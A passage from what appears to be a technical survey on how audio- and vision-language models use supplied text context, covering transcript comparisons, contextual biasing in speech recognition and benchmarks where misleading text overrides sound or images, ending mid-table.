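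That figure is probably too low, because a correct answer from any single piece removed a question from the list. A model that guessed independently among four options for each of N pieces would be right at least once with probability 1 − (3/4)<sup>N</sup>, which is 44% for two pieces and 76% for five. Guesses about the same question are not actually independent, and the paper doesn't state how many pieces this count used, so the size of the error is unknown. The result is good evidence that most of these questions need only a short stretch of sound, but weaker evidence that only 1% require the whole clip.

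It also does not show that the models ignore most of what they receive. If the speaker names a city once, a careful human listener also needs only the piece of audio containing the name. Lan and Walter (2026), in *Seeing without Looking*, degraded and partly covered images and found that a vision-language model's internal support for the correct answer may weaken before the answer changes, so an unchanged answer can hide a real loss. When the model's probabilities are available, they are a more sensitive measure than its answers.

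### A transcript in place of the sound

For speech, replacing the recording with its transcript tests whether the model uses anything beyond the words. Tan and Zhang (2026) ran this test on *GlobeAudio*, a set of 5,637 four-option questions about clips of unscripted speech in six languages. Native speakers wrote the questions and favoured ones that depend on the audio, such as what a speaker's tone implies. Qwen3-Omni-Flash answered in three conditions:

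| What the model received | Accuracy | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 47.20% | – |
| The question and a transcript | 63.42% | 16.22 points |
| The question and the recording | 72.11% | 8.69 points |

The recording added 24.91 points in all, and about a third of that came from something the transcript lacked. Tan and Zhang think the likely source is prosody (the rhythm, stress and intonation of speech). Transcription errors could also have contributed, since the paper doesn't state where the transcripts for this test came from. Gemini 3.1 Pro showed a similar gap, scoring 82.68% with the recordings and 72.04% with Whisper transcripts, though Whisper's errors certainly account for some of that gap.

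Without a recording or a transcript, Qwen3-Omni-Flash kept 65% of its score on GlobeAudio, the same share that Foo and colleagues' models kept on MMAU. Tan and Zhang take their result as proof that shortcuts are not enough to do well, whereas Foo and colleagues treat theirs as a warning about the benchmark. Both readings fit the GlobeAudio numbers, since the recording adds almost 25 points, but the model still scores about 22 points above guessing from the wording of the questions alone.

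If the transcript does as well as the recording, the model may still have heard everything. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* defines the acoustic surplus of a task as the information that the audio A carries about the correct answer Y, minus the information that the transcript T carries:

acoustic surplus = I(A; Y) − I(T; Y)

For the topic of a news story, the surplus is close to zero, so one would expect equal scores even from a perfect listener. The comparison also needs the same language model on both sides. When a cascade used Ultravox's own language model, its agreement with Ultravox on common-sense questions rose from 0.65 to 0.78 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), so part of the original difference came from the language model rather than from hearing.

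The cleanest test keeps the words fixed and varies only the sound. *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (Mangla, 2026) does this with 183 scenarios for telephone agents. In one, a customer agrees to have the power disconnected, but a medical monitor is beeping in the background, so the rules require a hold. Mangla measured how much better each system did with the audio than with an exact transcript, then subtracted the same difference for a pipeline that reads only Whisper's output. The result was reliably above zero for 11 of the 23 systems that could take the test.

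A system may fail this test even though it can recognize the sound. All four leading systems identified the monitor when asked, but none applied the hold. The study is a single author's preprint, most of its speech is synthetic, and no person checked the sound cue in 247 of the 309 scored clips.

### Text that conflicts with the recording

A conflict test gives the model misleading context, such as a contact list with "John" when the speaker says "Joan". If the model writes "Joan" without the list but "John" with it, the list changed its answer. The test measures which source the model relies on, not how well it recognizes speech.

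Suppose two recognisers each write the wrong listed name in 30% of such conflicts. Without a list, one gets 98% of the names right and the other 65%. The more accurate recogniser is replacing names it can identify. The other may be following the list mainly when it can't make out the name, which is sensible if such lists are usually right. Interpreting conflict results therefore requires the same model's results on the same recordings without the list. Flip pairs also help, because they separate the list's influence from a bias towards one name.

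### A minimal test set

The five conditions from the "call Joan" example are enough for a useful small test. It needs perhaps 200 recordings, each containing one spoken name that has a similar-sounding alternative. Each recording of "Joan" needs a matching recording of "John". The model transcribes each recording under the four conditions that keep the sound. In the fifth, it receives silence and the helpful list. Because silence can itself affect a model's output, the experimenter should repeat this condition twice, once with no audio and once with unrelated speech. The experimenter keeps the instruction the same throughout and counts refusals separately.

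The results below are invented. The first four rows give the share of spoken names that each model wrote correctly.

| Condition | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| No context | 80% | 75% |
| Helpful context | 98% | 76% |
| Irrelevant context | 78% | 75% |
| Misleading context | 44% | 74% |
| **Average of the four** | **75%** | **75%** |
| Recording removed: wrote a listed name anyway | 90% | 2% |

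Model A relies too much on context. It wrote at least 36% of the names correctly without a list but incorrectly with the misleading one. Its 80% without context shows that it can use the audio, although the last row alone might suggest that it doesn't. Model B makes almost no use of the lists. With 200 recordings, each percentage near 75% has a margin of error of about six points, so the small differences in its column aren't meaningful.

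Running the test on both clear and noisy versions of the recordings would show whether Model A follows the wrong list only when the name is hard to hear.

The averages are equal only because each condition has the same weight, and the conditions will not be equally common in real use. If every list were either helpful or misleading, Model A would get more names right than Model B whenever more than 58% of the lists were helpful.

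## When does context help a model recognise its input?

Speech recognisers favour words that were common in their training data, so they can mistake a rare name for a common word that fits the sound less well. Contextual biasing corrects for this by raising the probability of words on a list of those likely to come up. A user may type in the list, or a program may take it from a contact book or the conversation so far. In terms of Bayes' rule, this changes the odds that context gives a word, without changing how strongly the sound supports it.

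In an invented example, a recogniser initially treats the company name "Exane" as 1,000 times less probable than "exam". The sound favours "Exane" by 50 to 1, so "exam" still wins by 20 to 1. If the list makes "Exane" 100 times more probable, the name wins by 5 to 1. A boost of 100,000 would cause over-biasing, because "Exane" would then win by 2 to 1 even when the speaker had said "exam" and the sound favoured that word by 50 to 1.

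### Errors on listed words and on the rest

A single error rate can't show whether a list corrected names at the expense of other words. Many researchers therefore use a pair of measures that Huber and Waibel trace to *Contextualized Streaming End-to-End Speech Recognition with Trie-Based Deep Biasing and Shallow Fusion* (2021). The biased word error rate (B-WER) covers the spoken words that are on the list, and the unbiased word error rate (U-WER) covers all the others. If s is the share of spoken words that are on the list, then:

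WER = s × B-WER + (1 − s) × U-WER

Suppose someone says "Joan moved the dawn call with Exane" and the list contains Joan, Exane and Don.

| | Output | B-WER | U-WER | WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the list | John moved the dawn call with exam | 2 of 2 (100%) | 0 of 5 (0%) | 2 of 7 (29%) |
| With the list | Joan moved the Don call with Exane | 0 of 2 (0%) | 1 of 5 (20%) | 1 of 7 (14%) |

The list corrected both names but turned "dawn" into "Don". WER still fell, because listed words make up two sevenths of this sentence. In ordinary speech their share is much smaller, so a small rise in the error rate on other words can outweigh a large drop on names.

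In Huber and Waibel's results for the recogniser Qwen3-ASR on audiobooks, a list with the right words and 250 unspoken ones cut the error rate on listed words (B-WER) from 17.2% to 10.95%, but raised the rate on other words (U-WER) from 2.24% to 3.05%. About 5% of the spoken words were on the list, so the gain lowered overall WER by 0.3 points while the added errors raised it by almost 0.8, and overall WER rose from 2.98% to 3.44%. Someone who needs the names right might still prefer the transcript made with the list.

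Stronger biasing can also do more damage. *Contextualized End-to-End Speech Recognition with Contextual Phrase Prediction Network* (2023) compared two methods on lists of about 4,000 phrases. Keyword boosting reduced the error rate on listed words (B-WER) by a relative 6.9%, and a trained biasing component reduced it by 29.2%. Using both reduced it further, but their effects on the error rate for other words (U-WER) also added up.

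### A topic, a film title or the names themselves

ContextASR-Bench compares vague context with specific context. It has over 40,000 synthetic recordings in English and Mandarin, with more than 300,000 names and technical terms. The table shows results for six audio-language models on English conversations about films. The models received no context, the film's title, or a list of the names in the conversation.

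| Model | Names missed, no context | Names missed, film title | Names missed, names listed | WER, no context | WER, names listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 44.9% | 40.0% | 32.9% | 14.2% | 14.0% |
| Baichuan-Omni-1.5 | 30.8% | 26.0% | 5.5% | 11.1% | 9.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 29.3% | 27.3% | 12.9% | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| Baichuan-Audio | 23.3% | 17.8% | 3.6% | 9.5% | 5.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 20.5% | 18.4% | 9.2% | 5.8% | 5.3% |
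| Kimi-Audio | 17.7% | 16.5% | 11.3% | 4.6% | 4.7% |

The title reduced the share of missed names by 1.2 to 5.5 percentage points, although it contains none of those names. In the benchmark's English single-speaker recordings, the vague context was only a subject label, and it changed that share by at most one point. Wang and colleagues conclude that current models have trouble using such a broad hint to retrieve specific knowledge.

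Listing the names helped much more, but the two lowest figures in that column are misleading. Wang and colleagues observed that both Baichuan models sometimes repeated names from the prompt instead of transcribing the speech. The measure does not count added names, and every listed name occurs in the recording, so a model can score well by copying the list.

The benchmark also provides little evidence about unclear speech, because Wang and colleagues discarded any synthetic recording for which even the better of two speech recognisers' transcripts differed from the text in 3% or more of its speech sounds.

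### Natural speech in eight Indian languages

IndicContextEval uses natural recordings of 555 speakers from 23 professional fields, and its lists are less tailored to each recording. Each list contains 20 to 30 terms chosen at random from the vocabulary of the speaker's field, whether or not the speaker uses them. The table gives WER for six of the seven prompt levels. The omitted level, which doesn't name the language, produced more errors than the language-only prompt in all four models.

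| Prompt | GPT-4o Transcribe | Gemini 3 Flash | Sarvam Audio | Gemma-3N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language only | 28.6% | 18.9% | 16.9% | 38.7% |
| Field, region and speaking style as structured data | 28.4% | 19.3% | 16.8% | 52.2% |
| Short description in plain language | 26.1% | 18.4% | 16.4% | 40.2% |
| Terms from the right field, in English | 28.0% | 19.9% | 16.8% | 46.4% |
| Terms from the right field, in the language's own script | 26.0% | 17.5% | 15.7% | 43.1% |
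| Terms from the wrong field | 28.5% | 19.7% | 16.7% | 48.0% |

Joshi and colleagues ran a fifth model, the conventional recogniser IndicConformer, only as a baseline with the language specified. Gemini 3 Flash, like GPT-4o Transcribe, used the context. With the right terms in the right script, the share of names and terms that Gemini got wrong fell from 25.9% to 17.4%, the lowest in the study. Sarvam Audio, the "context-blind" model, still had the lowest WER at every level. Two of the paper's authors work at Sarvam AI, which makes that model.

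Context made Gemma-3N's transcription less accurate. Joshi and colleagues attribute the errors it made with a list of wrong terms to blind reliance on that list. But correct structured data reduced accuracy more than the wrong terms did, and the right terms in English reduced it almost as much. The wrong terms also raised the error rate on names and terms by only 0.75 points. The form of these prompts seems to disrupt transcription whether or not their content is right.

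The form of the context also mattered for the other models. The same terms helped much more when written in the transcript's script than in English. For GPT-4o Transcribe, a description of the topic lowered WER by 2.5 points, about as much as the best list of terms did, so much of its gain may come from information about the topic rather than from copying the spelling of particular terms.

### What happens as the list grows

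The lists in both benchmarks are short, but a company might want to supply hundreds of names. Huber and Waibel compared three audio-language models and two dedicated biasing methods built on Whisper. They gave each system the rare words spoken in a recording, plus up to 250 rare words from other recordings as distractors. The table gives B-WER on about 48 hours of YouTube speech.

| System | No list | Spoken words only | With 10 distractors | With 100 | With 250 | With 250, after filtering |
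|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper, method A | 48.1% | 16.9% | 17.1% | 17.2% | 17.2% | – |
| Whisper, method B | 48.1% | 5.7% | 5.8% | 6.2% | 6.7% | – |
| Qwen3-ASR | 56.8% | 24.5% | 20.8% | 41.3% | 48.3% | 25.7% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 51.6% | 5.1% | 9.6% | 20.9% | 27.0% | 8.7% |
| VibeVoice-ASR | 60.2% | 4.2% | 11.7% | 21.4% | 27.9% | 8.7% |

When the context contained only the spoken words, VibeVoice-ASR and Qwen3-Omni did best. With ten distractors added, method B did better than both, and with 250 its B-WER was about a quarter of theirs.

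The dedicated methods hold up better partly because of their design. At each step, method A selects the single most relevant entry or none, so the other entries have no effect on the output. Method B adds every entry to the recogniser's vocabulary as one extra token, which lets it write a whole name in one step. Huber and Waibel also trained both methods on lists filled up to 200 entries with unspoken words. The language models take in the whole list as text and did better on words near the start of the prompt.

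Huber and Waibel filtered the word list before recognition by asking Qwen3-Omni whether each listed word occurs in each recording. The filter kept 94 to 99% of the listed words that were spoken and left an average of one to four words per recording. With the shorter lists, Qwen3-Omni's own B-WER on the YouTube speech fell from 27.0% to 8.7%. Much of its difficulty with long lists therefore lies in finding the right entry rather than in hearing the word.

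The filter takes a lot of compute, because a list of 250 words requires 250 extra passes over each recording. It also discards some correct words. When the list held no distractors, filtering raised VibeVoice-ASR's B-WER from 4.2% to 8.2%.

The dedicated methods do poorly when none of the spoken words are on the list. On recordings of earnings calls, 250 distractors raised method B's B-WER from 18.7% to 29.0%. Most of method B's extra errors with distractors came from over-biasing. All three language models, by contrast, did slightly better with the list of distractors than with no list.

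Language models can also use the meaning of the context. Huber and Waibel give the example of a prompt containing "Eastern Asia", "Pacific Rim" and "Indo-China", which could lead a language model to write "Far East" rather than the similar-sounding "forest". A biasing method that only matches listed words can't do this. They did not test the example, but the gains from film titles and topic descriptions suggest that such cues have a modest effect.

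### A test on oral histories that found no change

The most careful test of context in everyday use, *No Detectable Change in Side-Level WER from Prompt-Level Context*, found no overall benefit. The researchers used gpt-4o-transcribe and Gemini 2.5 Flash to transcribe 19 cassette sides, about 10.6 hours of degraded audio, from interviews recorded in the 1970s and 1980s for a private collection in Skagway, Alaska. They registered their hypotheses and fixed their scoring code before scoring the full set of results.

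Each model transcribed every side three times, once with no prompt, once with general instructions, and once with the full prompt the transcription tool normally sends. The full prompt included the speakers' names, a short biography and 34 terms, such as local place names and railway vocabulary. Comparing transcripts of the same side controls for how hard each side is to transcribe.

Going from no prompt to the full prompt changed gpt-4o-transcribe's WER by a median of +0.6 points (95% interval −1.1 to +1.0) and Gemini's by a median of −0.4 points (−2.5 to +7.0). Gemini's interval was wide because some of its transcripts repeated the same passage over and over. The reference transcripts were hand-corrected from drafts that a model had written with context, which should, if anything, have favoured the full prompt.

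The test had enough power to detect a large benefit. The study's first author had earlier found that prompts roughly halved the WER of two smaller Whisper models on air-traffic-control recordings. A similar effect here would have lowered the median WER of gpt-4o-transcribe by about 17 points. The test can't rule out an effect of about one point. The 19 sides come from only eight interviewees, and the researchers hadn't specified in advance how small an effect they would treat as no effect. When they transcribed four of the sides five more times, repeated runs differed by more than the 0.6-point difference they had measured.

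Any benefit from the vocabulary list would barely have shown in WER, because listed words made up only 4.6% of the spoken words. Without a prompt, gpt-4o-transcribe got 23.7% of the listed words wrong, so correcting all of those errors would have lowered WER by only about 1.1 points. With the list, the error rate on listed words fell to 22.0%, which lowers WER by less than 0.1 points. The error rate on complete listed phrases fell from 29% to 23%.

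The prompt affected the output, but not always for the better. With the full prompt, gpt-4o-transcribe produced 75 more of the 961 listed phrases that speakers had said. The number of listed phrases it produced beyond those in the reference also rose, from 18 to 48. The registered measure of over-biasing did not detect this increase because it used the median change per side, which was zero. The researchers made these counts after seeing the main result, so the counts are weaker evidence than the registered tests.

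The result applies only to context supplied in a prompt. The researchers did not test dedicated biasing methods like those of Huber and Waibel, which they name as the natural next candidate.

### What worked examples teach

Worked examples could in principle teach a model more than a list can, because they pair a recording with its correct answer. In *When Demonstrations Fail*, Piao, Liao and colleagues (2026) gave six audio-language models up to eight examples each. The tasks were transcribing speech, recognising emotion, identifying the speaker's gender, and answering questions from MMAU. They also required answers in a particular format, such as capital letters.

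They then removed the written guidance in stages. The first prompts described both the task and the answer format. Next they removed the format instruction, and then the task description, leaving only recordings and correctly formatted answers. They left MMAU out of the last stage because its questions can't be answered if they are removed from the prompt.

The models mostly learned answer format from the examples. With full instructions, a single example raised the share of Phi-4-Multimodal's answers in the right format from 60% to 99%, but task accuracy hardly changed for it or the other models. With only recordings and answers in the prompt, most models did worse on most tasks than they had with a written description.

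To find out what models learn from the examples, Piao and colleagues tested two models without written guidance and shuffled the example answers so that each recording had the wrong one. Accuracy on emotion stayed about the same, so the models had learned which labels were allowed rather than how an angry voice sounds. When the team blocked the models' access to the example answers, accuracy on emotion and gender fell almost to zero. Blocking the example recordings usually reduced accuracy less.

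Transcription was an exception, since shuffling the answers and blocking the recordings both raised WER considerably. This may be because, without a task description, only a matching transcript shows that the task is to transcribe.

Examples may help more when they come from the same speaker as the test recording. In *In-Context Learning Boosts Speech Recognition via Human-like Adaptation*, Roll, Graham and colleagues (2025) gave Phi-4-Multimodal up to 12 transcribed utterances. Average WER fell by 1.2 points (a relative reduction of 19.7%), and the benefit was largest when the speaker was the same. Piao and colleagues took their transcription examples from a separate collection of recordings, so the examples contained no information about the test speaker's voice.

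The evidence that examples teach a model a speaker's voice is promising but limited. One speaker, whose WER fell from 63.9% to 41.0%, accounts for over half of the average gain if the study's 36 speakers count equally. For non-native speakers in one collection, a single example raised WER from 6.5% to 10.5%, and 12 examples reduced it to 6.2%, only slightly below where it started.

### The conditions under which context has helped

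The claim that context helps models recognise rare words is well supported. Every system that Huber and Waibel tested made far fewer errors on rare words when given a list of exactly the ones spoken. Method B's B-WER on the YouTube speech fell by 42 points, while its U-WER barely changed. None of these studies put common words on the lists for comparison, so they don't measure how much rarity matters.

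Bayes' rule predicts that context should help more when speech is hard to make out, but the evidence for this is only indirect. A list of the spoken words lowered Qwen3-Omni's B-WER by 10.6 points on the easier of two audiobook collections and by 19.4 points on the harder one. However, the harder recordings left more errors to correct, and the list removed a slightly smaller share of them. Context brought almost no overall improvement on the cassette recordings, which were harder still. A direct test would add different amounts of noise to the same recordings.

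There is good evidence that short, relevant lists help models that read the list in a prompt. In the YouTube results, the benefit shrank quickly as the list included more words that weren't spoken. Dedicated methods depend much less on short lists, but this advantage may not extend to large commercial systems. Durmus and colleagues, most of whom work at the speech technology company Argmax, found that prompting and boosting reached similar accuracy in large-scale systems.

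**There is evidence that training a model to use context helps, but it is not sufficient.** In *RLBR* (2026), Phi-4-Multimodal did well with lists of 100 words and worse with longer ones. Fine-tuning on examples with lists improved its results across list sizes, and reinforcement learning that rewarded transcribing listed words correctly cut B-WER by a further 28 to 44%. *PROFASR-BENCH* (2025) found in tests with synthetic English speech that a model can accept prompts without making much use of them, which it calls the context-utilisation gap. Qwen3-ASR's developers trained it specifically to use context, but on the YouTube speech it gained less from the list of spoken words than either of the other language models.

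## How often does misleading context override sound or image?

Misleading text overrides a recording or image in about 1% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and the test. The audio version of GPT-4o, for example, followed a false transcript in 23% of conflicts about what a speaker had said, but a false description in 95% of conflicts about a speaker's tone of voice.

### True, false and unrelated descriptions

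*When Audio and Text Disagree* (Wang, Deng et al., 2025) introduces MCR-Bench, a benchmark of 3,000 samples. Its tasks are answering questions about everyday sounds, identifying vocal sounds other than speech, and naming the emotion in lines from the television series *Friends*. For each sample, GPT-4o wrote one true and one false statement. For example, when the correct answer to "Are people speaking?" was yes, the false statement was "There are no people speaking." A third text described an unrelated recording. The prompt stated that the text might be accurate, inaccurate or irrelevant, and instructed the model being tested to use it with discretion.

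The table gives average accuracy for the seven open models in the study, calculated from their individual results.

| Task | No text | True text | Unrelated text | False text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about sounds | 72.7% | 96.6% | 67.9% | 6.8% |
| Vocal sounds | 52.6% | 90.2% | 46.7% | 10.4% |
| Emotion | 37.7% | 96.6% | 35.5% | 2.3% |

The true statements contain the answer, so the high scores in that column mostly show that the models can copy from the text. When the statements were false, the models gave almost no correct answers. Qwen2-Audio's score on the questions about sounds fell from 87.5% to 1.5%, although it could have avoided the drop by ignoring the text.

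Following the text is less clearly a mistake when a model can hardly do the task without it. Gazelle identified only 18.2% of the vocal sounds from audio alone, then scored 100% with true text and 0% with false text. By Bayes' rule, a model that recognizes so few sounds should rely on text that is usually right. This doesn't justify Qwen2-Audio's results on the sound questions. Half of the relevant statements in MCR-Bench are false, so models should answer from the sound. The prompt didn't give the models this proportion, but it did include a warning about the text.

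The study also reports a text influence rate, which was above 95% for false text in most cases. The printed formula divides the number of answers that changed from right to wrong by the total number of samples. The reported values don't fit that formula, because Qwen2-Audio's rate on the sound questions is 98.3% even though only 87.5% of its answers were right without text. The values make sense if the divisor is instead the number of answers that were right without text.

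Audio Flamingo 2 resisted false text best on two of the tasks, with 35.3% accuracy on sounds and 15.9% on emotion, but its accuracy on vocal sounds fell to 1.3%. Model size made little difference. False text overturned 66% of the 0.5-billion-parameter version's correct answers and 59% of the 3-billion-parameter version's.

The models were also confident when they were wrong. Wang and colleagues measured the confidence of Qwen2-Audio and SeaLLMs-Audio by the highest token probability, which was about as high with false text as with true text, and sometimes higher. One would expect this from copying, since a false answer is as easy to copy as a true one. The similar confidence levels also mean a developer couldn't catch these errors by discarding low-confidence answers.

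When the text was false, asking Qwen2-Audio to prioritise the audio raised its accuracy on the sound questions only from 1.5% to 1.8%. Warning it about its bias towards text worked better, but the paper gives the resulting accuracy as 17.4% in one place and 6.9% in another. Fine-tuning had a larger effect. The team trained a LoRA correction on 1,000 samples from the sound and emotion tasks, all with mismatched text, and left out vocal sounds to test whether the effect would carry over to them.

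| Task | No text, before training | False text, before → after | True text, before → after | Unrelated text, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about sounds | 87.5% | 1.5% → 42.1% | 100% → 90.9% | 75.5% → 89.2% |
| Emotion | 41.8% | 0% → 43.8% | 100% → 60.6% | 27.8% → 47.2% |
| Vocal sounds (not trained) | 85.4% | 11.8% → 17.7% | 99.8% → 96.2% | 85.7% → 92.1% |

The trained model did about as well on emotion with false text as the original model did with no text. It also lost about two thirds of the benefit of true text. On vocal sounds, the trained model still followed false text over the audio most of the time.

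### One changed word in a transcript

*When Audio-LLMs Don't Listen* (Billa, 2026) tests models on conflicts between spoken words and a transcript. Its dataset, ALME, has 57,602 conflicts in English, German, French, Italian, Portuguese, Arabic, Japanese and Chinese. Each pairs a short recording of natural speech with a transcript that differs in a single element, such as "five cats" where the speaker says "three cats". The model answers a question about that element, with both versions as options. The prompt states that the transcript may be incorrect and instructs the model to answer from what it hears.

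The text dominance ratio (TDR) is the share of valid answers that follow the transcript:

TDR = answers that follow the text / (answers that follow the text + answers that follow the audio)

A TDR of 0 means the model always followed the recording, and a TDR of 1 means it always followed the transcript. The table gives TDR as a percentage.

| Model | Accuracy with audio alone | TDR | TDR that weak hearing could explain |
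|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 97.2% | 16.6% | 5.6% |
| GPT-4o (audio) | 92.7% | 23.2% | 14.6% |
| Ultravox v0.6 | 82.2% | 48.8% | 35.6% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 77.9% | 63.2% | 44.2% |

The last column is a rough estimate calculated from the second, assuming that a model either identifies the answer from the recording or guesses between the two options. Gemini got 2.8% of the audio-only questions wrong, so it presumably guessed on about 5.6% and got half of those right by luck. If it followed the transcript whenever it would otherwise have guessed, its TDR would be 5.6%. By this estimate, weak audio perception accounts for much of the difference between the models, but each model's TDR is still 9 to 19 points higher than weak perception alone can explain.

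To test whether the models were just failing to follow the instruction, Billa replaced the recording with a Whisper transcript. The model had to choose between two texts, with the same warnings about which one to trust. Gemini followed the false transcript in 1.6% of these conflicts, compared with 16.6% when the other source was audio. GPT-4o's rate fell from 23.2% to 0.9%. Both models can therefore set aside a text when told to, but they do so much less reliably when the competing evidence is audio.

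The two Gemini figures don't cover exactly the same clips, because the text–text comparison leaves out the 6.7% in which Whisper got the key word wrong. This can't explain the gap, because even if Gemini had followed the false transcript in every excluded clip, its TDR on the rest would be 10.6%, more than six times the text–text figure. Some gap is reasonable, since a spoken word can be harder to identify than a written one.

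The rates also depend on the language. Gemini's TDR was 8.1% in English and 31.8% in Chinese, and GPT-4o's was 11.3% and 42.8%. Qwen2-Audio's was higher in English (69.2%) than in Chinese (56.2%). Only three of the eight languages had a native speaker check the questions, and each checked 40, so some of the variation could come from differences in question quality. But text–text rates stayed below 2% in every language, so question quality is a poor explanation for a gap this large.

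Billa then varied the prompt for Gemini on the English and Japanese conflicts:

| Instruction | TDR |
|---|---|
| The transcript may contain errors; answer from what you hear | 19.0% |
| The transcript is deliberately corrupted | 3.8% |
| Completely ignore the transcript | 7.9% |
| Transcribe the audio first, then answer from that | 33.0% |

Calling the text corrupted cut the rate by 80%. Billa recommends this wording as an immediate remedy for developers, but the result doesn't prove that Gemini relied more on the audio. If the transcript has "five" and the options are "three" and "five", a model told that the transcript is corrupted can choose "three" without any recording. Putting the same warning on correct transcripts would show whether the model used the audio or only picked the option that wasn't in the transcript.

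The result of asking Gemini to transcribe first is also hard to interpret. The required output format had fields for an answer, a confidence score and a brief rationale, but none for a transcript. If Billa kept that format for this prompt, Gemini may never have written a transcript. The prompt also left out the second warning that the transcript might be wrong.

### Tone of voice, background sounds and speakers

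In ALME, a model could get every answer right by transcribing accurately. *DEAF* (Xiong, Qi and colleagues, 2026) instead tests models on the emotion in a voice, the place suggested by background sounds, and the speaker's age and gender, which a transcript leaves out. Most of the recordings use synthetic speech, and human listeners confirmed that the relevant cues were audible.

DEAF has three levels of conflict, of which only levels 2 and 3 involve context. At level 1, the words conflict with the sound, as when someone says a cheerful sentence in a sad voice, and the prompt contains only the question. At level 2, the words and the sound agree, but the prompt describes the sound falsely, for example by stating that a happy speaker sounds "very sad and melancholic". Level 3 uses the level 1 recordings with a prompt that supports the misleading words.

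The table gives the share of answers that matched the sound.

| Model | Emotion: words mislead | Emotion: prompt misleads | Emotion: both mislead | Speaker: words mislead | Speaker: prompt misleads | Speaker: both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 15.9% | 0.1% | 54.7% | 52.2% | 34.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2.7% | 1.3% | 0.0% | 37.9% | 30.6% | 23.7% |
| GPT-4o (audio) | 0.4% | 1.3% | 0.0% | 0.9% | 0.0% | 3.4% |
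| Audio Flamingo 3 | 14.6% | 19.2% | 3.4% | 66.4% | 8.2% | 31.9% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 8.1% | 22.2% | 3.0% | 32.8% | 19.4% | 22.0% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 6.0% | 25.9% | 0.1% | 71.1% | 47.8% | 32.8% |
| SALMONN | 9.8% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 72.8% | 7.3% | 27.6% |

Guessing among the four emotions would give 25%, so scores far below that mean something steered the models to wrong answers. GPT-4o is the clearest case. It answered correctly 93.6% of the time when the prompt described the emotion correctly, but when the prompt was false and the words and voice both supported the correct answer, 94.8% of its answers matched the prompt. Its near-zero scores on speakers are less informative because they could reflect refusals, which the researchers ruled out only for emotion.

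Results for background sounds were similar to those for emotion. The best model, Qwen3-Omni, named the right environment in 14.3% of cases when the words were misleading, 29.8% when the prompt was, and 7.9% when both were.

Xiong and colleagues conclude that the models register changes in the sound but don't act on them. Their main evidence is a sensitivity score, based on pairs of recordings. In one recording the sound matches the words, and in the other it doesn't. A judge model marks the answers to both, and the score is the share of pairs in which the two marks differ. On emotion, many models scored above 80%.

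This score can't support the conclusion. A model that attends only to the words would answer "happy" whenever the sentence is cheerful. The judge would mark that answer right for a happy voice and wrong for a sad one, and the model would count as sensitive because the mark changed. A model that identified the emotion correctly both times would score zero. GPT-4o had a sensitivity of 94.0% on emotion at level 1 but an accuracy of 0.4%, as expected if it ignored the voice.

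The speaker results are better evidence for the same conclusion. Qwen3-Omni described the speaker correctly in 71.1% of the level 1 recordings, presumably from the voice, since the words suggested a different answer. Its accuracy on the same recordings fell to 32.8% when a false prompt accompanied them. So in at least 38% of cases, the model answered correctly from the recording alone but changed its answer when the prompt contradicted it. *Beyond Text Following* (2026) found this pattern in five audio-language models. The models gave the answer supported by the audio in 18.0% of conflicts, but in 76.6% without the conflicting text.

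A change in sound can shift a model's odds without changing its answer if the text favours that answer strongly enough. In an invented example, cheerful words favour "happy" over "sad" by 20 to 1, and the voice favours the emotion it expresses by 4 to 1. The combined odds of "happy" are then 80 to 1 with a happy voice and 5 to 1 with a sad one. Changing the voice shifts the odds sixteenfold, but the model answers "happy" either way.

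Researchers have also begun to trace such conflicts inside the models, for example in *Who Wins the Conflict?* (2026). However, *One Waveform, Two Stories* (2026) cautions that the causes found for conflicts between audio and supplied text may not explain conflicts within a single recording.

### Accurate text can also do harm

Even accurate context can make a model's judgment worse. In *SpeakerSleuth*, Lee, Pyo and colleagues (2026) gave twelve audio-language models five turns by one speaker from a dialogue and asked whether the voice stayed the same throughout. Each of the 606 dialogues had three versions: one unaltered, one with a turn changed by software to a voice of the other gender, and one with a turn changed to a similar voice. A second run added the other speakers' turns as text, which was accurate but held no information about the voice in question.

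The table shows six of the models. Its last column averages accuracy on unaltered and altered dialogues, including those with a similar voice, so guessing or always giving the same answer yields 50%. The averages with text are calculated from the study's results.

| Model | Unaltered dialogues judged correctly, audio only → with text | Gender switches detected, audio only → with text | Average accuracy, audio only → with text |
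|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.9% → 34.5% | 71.6% → 46.8% | 64.7% → 37.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.4% → 91.9% | 45.5% → 16.7% | 63.1% → 52.8% |
| OmniVinci | 81.6% → 98.7% | 46.1% → 2.3% | 57.5% → 50.3% |
| GPT-4o (audio) | 72.9% → 93.4% | 32.8% → 6.3% | 52.0% → 49.5% |
| Gemma-3n | 51.2% → 93.9% | 50.6% → 5.8% | 50.4% → 49.9% |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 78.8% → 61.5% | 24.9% → 39.2% | 51.7% → 50.1% |

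Lee and colleagues conclude that the models take a dialogue that reads naturally as a sign that the voice is consistent. For several models, the large drops in the middle column don't reflect a lost ability to hear the change. With audio only, Gemma-3n reported a change of voice in 50.6% of the dialogues with a gender switch and in 48.8% of the unaltered ones. It was effectively guessing, and the text only changed which answer it favored. Phi-4-Multimodal was also close to guessing, and the text shifted its answers in the opposite direction.

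The harm is clearer for models that had some success at the task. Adding the text removed most of Gemini 2.5 Flash's advantage over guessing and nearly all of OmniVinci's. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell below 50% because it reported a change more often in unaltered dialogues than in altered ones. A preference for coherent text doesn't explain that pattern. Adding unrelated text of the same length instead would help show whether the dialogue itself or just the longer prompt caused the decline.

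### Conflicts with images

Vision researchers measured the same problem before most of the audio studies were published. In *Words or Vision*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025) gave ten vision-language models images with matching, misleading or irrelevant text, and warned the models that the text might contain errors. Their text preference ratio, which resembles the TDR, covers only cases where a model's text-only and image-only answers differ, and it ignores answers that match neither.

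The table shows the ratio for four of the models when the text was misleading.

| Model | Photographs | Scanned documents | Mathematics with figures | Brand of a website |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 9.6% | 3.2% | 29.1% | 1.0% |
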